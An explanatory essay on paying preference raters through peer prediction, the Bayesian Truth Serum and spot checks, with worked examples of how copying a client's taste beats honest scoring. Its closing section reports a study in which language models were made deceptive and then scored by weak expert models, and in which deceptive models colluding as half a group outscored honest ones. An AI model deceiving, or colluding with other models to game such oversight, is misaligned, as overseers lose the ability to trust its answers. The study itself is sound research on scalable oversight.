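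In safety testing, carelessness can be as dangerous as shading results. A tester who skips half of her tests will miss about half of the rare faults that only one test would reveal, and nobody else's work will make up for it. So a company should be more reluctant to stop checking testers' work than to stop checking raters' tastes. It can rerun a sample of the tests, as the colleges repeated the auditors' readings, without considering whether the tester's conclusions please anyone.

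## Scoring reports when the right answer is unknown

When nobody can check an answer, as with questions of taste, a vendor can still use other raters' answers to set a rater's pay. Peer prediction does this by scoring her report on how well it helps predict another rater's. The method is meant to reward honest opinions without simply paying people to agree.

### Predicting another rater's report

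Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show why paying raters for agreement can reward dishonest reports. Their example concerns product reviews, but the same numbers can be applied to chatbot replies. Half the replies are good and half are poor. Raters like 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones, or 65% overall. A rater who dislikes a reply has reason to think it is poor, but there is still a 54% chance that another rater will like it. If the vendor pays her for matching the other rater, she can expect to earn more by saying that she likes it too.

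Under peer prediction, the vendor turns her report into a forecast about another rater, the reference rater. If she says she likes the reply, the forecast gives a 71% chance that the reference rater likes it, and if she says she dislikes it, the chance is 54%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report.

| Her report | Score if the reference rater likes the reply | Score if the reference rater dislikes it |
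|---|---|---|
| Likes it | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Dislikes it | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If she dislikes the reply, an honest report scores 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78), or −0.69 on average, while false praise scores −0.75. The honest report scores higher because the forecast is most accurate when it is based on what she really thinks. She doesn't need to do any of the arithmetic herself. The vendor can add a constant to every score so that nobody owes money, and can multiply the scores until careful reading is worth the effort.

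### What it means for honesty to be an equilibrium

Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium of this scheme, meaning that a rater who expects everyone else to report honestly can't raise her average score by misreporting. But honesty may not be her best choice if the others misreport. If they praise every reply, she scores −0.34 for praising a reply and −0.62 for reporting that she dislikes it. Universal praise is therefore also an equilibrium. It gives raters a higher score than universal honesty, which averages −0.63, and they can do it without reading the replies.

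Miller and colleagues answer that the raters can pay for one another's scores. Their total pay is then fixed, so they can't all earn more by colluding, although colluding would still let them skip the reading.

The proof assumes that the vendor knows how common good replies are and how often raters like each kind, and that the raters trust its figures. The vendor may be able to estimate these figures from past ratings. The proof also assumes that raters care only about their average pay, not about risk, and that the opinion the vendor asks for is the only information a rater has that helps to predict the reference rater's report.

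Prendergast's yes man violates the last assumption because he has a hint of the boss's view. Miller and colleagues conclude that no scoring rule can then separate his own opinion from his guess about the boss's. They suggest asking for each separately. For example, a reviewer on a mixed panel could say how good a proposal looks to an economist and how good to a computer scientist. Keeping the reference rater's identity secret can also help, unless every possible reference rater has the same hint.

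A rater may also gain something outside the scheme by giving a particular answer. Miller and colleagues propose making the scores valuable enough to outweigh such a gain, but that could be expensive. In the example, honesty is worth less than a tenth of a point to a rater who dislikes a reply. If praising it would bring her $1 worth of goodwill from the client, each point would have to be worth roughly $15. A rater who sincerely praised a reply would then earn about $13 less whenever the reference rater disliked it.

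### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a management scholar at MIT, proposed a scheme for vendors who don't know how common each opinion is. In his Bayesian Truth Serum, each rater gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, set out the score:

score of an answer = ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

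The geometric mean is an average found by multiplying the numbers and taking a root instead of adding and dividing. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted. The full scheme also scores the predictions.

Suppose raters are choosing between a blunt and a warm reply to the panicking presenter. Sixty percent prefer the blunt reply and predict that 55% of all raters will choose it. The other 40% prefer the warm reply and predict that 40% of all raters will choose the blunt one. The geometric mean of the predictions for the blunt reply is 48.4%, so a rater who chooses it scores ln(0.60/0.484), or 0.21. A rater who chooses the warm reply scores −0.23.

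The raters who honestly chose the warm reply lose points, but they had good reason to expect to gain them. They thought 60% of people shared their taste and that people with the opposite taste would predict a lower figure, so they expected the warm reply to be chosen more often than the average prediction. Raters who prefer the blunt reply reason the same way about theirs. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, a habit psychologists have found in dozens of studies.

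The proof that honesty is an equilibrium also requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions exactly, and they note that the scheme has other equilibria.

The effect of shading on the scores depends on whether raters expect it from one another. Suppose a quarter of the raters automatically mark the warm reply. If everyone allows for this, the blunt reply's actual and predicted shares fall in the same proportion, so it still scores 0.21, while the warm reply scores −0.14. If nobody foresees the shading, the warm reply is more common than predicted. It then scores 0.09 and the blunt reply −0.07, so the raters who shaded earn more. If everybody marks the warm reply and correctly predicts that everybody will, every answer scores ln(1/1), or zero, and the vendor learns nothing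 about anyone's taste.

Weaver and Prelec tested the scheme on people who had a reason to exaggerate. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised; 24 of the items were made up. In some groups the top-scoring third won $25, while in the control groups a random third did. The researchers also offered some people in each condition 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

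Without the serum, the 10 cents led people to claim more items, both real and invented. People paid by the serum claimed about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, even when they could also earn the 10 cents. The researchers had told them that honesty would raise their scores, so that assurance could explain part of the effect. But in another experiment, people who received the payments without any explanation still claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

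This is the closest test in humans of whether such a score still works when there is a competing incentive. But the 10 cents always rewarded the same answer, as if the client wanted a "yes" every time. A client's preferred answer can change from item to item, and raters who know it can all change their answers to match.

### Scoring many items at once

Later versions of peer prediction score a rater's answers to many items, which makes universal praise worthless. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe one by Shnayder and colleagues that builds on earlier work by Dasgupta and Ghosh. For each item that two raters share, it pays

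score = (1 if they agree, 0 if not) − chance agreement

Chance agreement is how often two raters' answers would match if the vendor compared their answers on different items. Two raters who each say "good" 90% of the time would match by chance 82% of the time. Two who always say "good" would always match by chance, so they earn nothing for agreeing.

Other versions pay for mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If both answers are equally common and two raters agree on a share a of the items, their reports have

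1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of mutual information. Raters who agree half the time share none, and raters who always agree share one bit.

### When everyone knows what the client wants

Suppose raters judge which of two replies gives better advice. Each reply is equally likely to be better, and each rater is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. All the raters also know which reply the client prefers. The client is equally likely to prefer either reply, regardless of which gives better advice. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

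| What the two raters do | Agreement | Chance agreement | Score for agreement beyond chance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 58% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.02 bits |
| Both copy the client | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| One is honest, one copies | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Both always choose the reply on the left | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The multi-item score rewards copying about six times as much as honesty, and mutual information rewards it more than fifty times as much. The subtraction that keeps universal praise from scoring well doesn't help against copying, because copied answers vary from item to item as honest ones do.

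Honesty is still an equilibrium, since a lone copier among honest raters earns nothing. But if the vendor compares each rater with a randomly chosen colleague, a rater earns more by copying once about 14% of her colleagues copy. If the vendor scores raters by mutual information, 2% is enough. Copying is also less work, since she doesn't have to read the replies.

A vendor that knows which reply the client favours on each item can remove this advantage by grouping the items by favoured reply and calculating chance agreement separately within each group. Copiers give the same answer to every item in a group, so their chance agreement is 100% and their score is zero, while honest raters still score 0.08. This correction fails if the raters coordinate on a cue the vendor hasn't thought of, such as which reply is longer.

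### Occasional checks against the truth

Gao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method that works for three or more people, scores them only by their reports and doesn't need to know in advance how opinions are distributed. For any such method, there are situations in which everybody would earn more by reporting something easy to see than by making the effort to judge quality. They had in mind students who mark one another's essays and can see at a glance how long an essay is or how many grammatical errors it has. The method can't distinguish the opinion it is meant to collect from anything else the raters have in common.

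Gao and colleagues compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator judges some items chosen at random, and on those items the rater's pay depends on how well she matches the evaluator. On the rest she receives a fixed sum. Careful, honest work is then her best choice whatever her colleagues do, as long as the share of items checked is at least

p = c / (H − L)

Here c is the reward that would just offset her effort on one item, H is her average reward on a checked item if she works honestly, and L is her average reward if she makes no effort.

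Suppose the vendor also uses the multi-item score for these checks, at $1 a point, and the evaluator is always right. An honest rater from the earlier example matches the evaluator 70% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, so she earns 20 cents per checked item. A copier earns nothing. If a rater needs 5 cents per item to make reading the replies worth the effort, the vendor has to check a quarter of the items.

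The vendor might hope to manage with fewer checks by paying for peer agreement on the unchecked items instead of a fixed sum. But that gives copiers 50 cents on each unchecked item and honest raters only 8. For honesty to pay at least as well as copying, the vendor would need

0.20p + 0.08(1 − p) − 0.05 ≥ 0.50(1 − p)

This requires p to be at least 76%, which means three times as many checks as with the fixed sum. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the general peer prediction methods they knew of never reduces the number of checks needed.

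One reply is that the theorems show only that tempting situations exist, not that raters will end up in them, since people who never talk to one another may not settle on the same cue. This is a fair defence when the possible cues are obscure, but a client's well-known taste is an obvious cue. The original schemes of Miller and Prelec also fall outside the theorems, because Miller's requires knowing the distribution of opinions in advance and Prelec's guarantee requires an unlimited number of raters. Even so, Miller's scheme is still vulnerable to raters who all give praise, and both schemes are vulnerable to raters who share a hint.

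A stronger objection is that questions of taste have no truth to check against. Gao and colleagues' scheme allows the evaluator to make mistakes, as long as they aren't biased in any direction. Another rater's protected label could meet this condition. If that rater is also right only 70% of the time, honest work earns 8 cents per check instead of 20, and the vendor has to check 63% of the items. The vendor could instead make each point worth $5, which would reduce that share to 12.5%. As with gold answers, the evaluator would have to be independent of the client.

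A hierarchy might let trusted judgements cover more evaluators. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and others in which trusted evaluators check only the top layer of students, and students in each lower layer are scored against students above them. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, provided that everyone knows which layer they are in. Annotation companies already have layers of reviewers, but the top layer is checked against the client's expectations instead of trusted judgements.

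### Experiments with people

Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also report that a marking system that used only spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) reports one of the favourable experiments, which tested several social and financial incentives on an online labour market. Workers did a content analysis task, answering questions about material they were shown. They were more accurate when the researchers both asked them to think about how their peers would respond and offered them money. The other incentives generally had weak effects. Accuracy varied a good deal with the difficulty of the task, and workers in India did worse than American workers under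 every incentive.

Thinking about other people's answers may have made the workers look more carefully, but a rater would do the same thing to work out what everyone expects the client to want. The experiment measured accuracy and didn't give the workers a client's taste to copy, so it can't show which effect would be larger among raters under review.

No published trial appears to have paid human preference raters by peer prediction. Liu and colleagues instead offered their raters a bonus based on gold questions. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), which covers collecting preferences from crowds, does however cite Miller's method.

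### Experiments with AI models

The most extensive recent test used AI models in place of people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, wanted to evaluate models that are too capable for their judges. Their method scores each model's answer to a question as follows:

1. Several models answer the question.
2. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target) without seeing any of the other answers.
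3. The expert estimates that probability again after reading a different model's answer (the source).
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The method repeats this for every pair of answers and every expert. A source scores well if its answer makes other answers easier to predict. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to predict their answers and doesn't need to judge which are correct.

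Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models and experts start from the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof assumes that each participant has a single private answer and no other cue to share, which explains the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues. A further theorem allows beliefs to differ, and shows that a participant can gain only a little by misreporting if there are enough participants and experts from the same population. Halving this gain requires slightly more than twice as many participants and experts.

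With the 70%-accurate raters, this method would reward copying too. An expert who expects honest reports gives the target's answer a 50% chance beforehand and a 58% chance after seeing a source that agrees. Agreement therefore earns log₂(0.58/0.50), or 0.21 bits, and disagreement loses 0.25 bits. Honest raters average 0.02 bits. Raters who copy the client always agree with each other, so they would earn 0.21 bits even if the expert never suspected copying. If the expert learned of it, their score would rise to 1 bit.

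#### Restoring an untruthful model

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then had four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The method never used the answer key.

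This restored most of the lost accuracy. Asking an AI judge to rate the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues also found that AI judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the source's answer because it can't solve the problem alone, so a misleading source harms the expert's prediction more and loses more points.

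The advantage disappears when a strong judge is available. At half a billion parameters, the expert's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct, compared with −0.02 for a judge of the same size. At 7 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.16 for the expert and 0.24 for the judge. An honest version of a model scored higher than a deceptive version of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models were used.

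#### Models that deceive together

The theorems cover a participant who misreports alone, and Qiu and colleagues call collusion an open problem. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models lost points when they were a minority but outscored the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, however, switching from deception to honesty raised a model's own score on average, even when most of the others were deceptive.

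These participants were models, which, unlike employees, had no client to please or contract to lose. Most of the deceptive ones were instructed to deceive, though the researchers also tested one that had learned to mislead people through RLHF. The questions had known right answers, so the researchers could tell which models were truthful.

The method also did best on the subjects least like a rater's work. Averaged by subject, its scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the less accurate answers tended to score higher (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues suspect that models hold more similar prior beliefs about science than about other subjects. Raters choosing between a warm reply and a blunt one may share even fewer beliefs, apart from what they have heard about the client.
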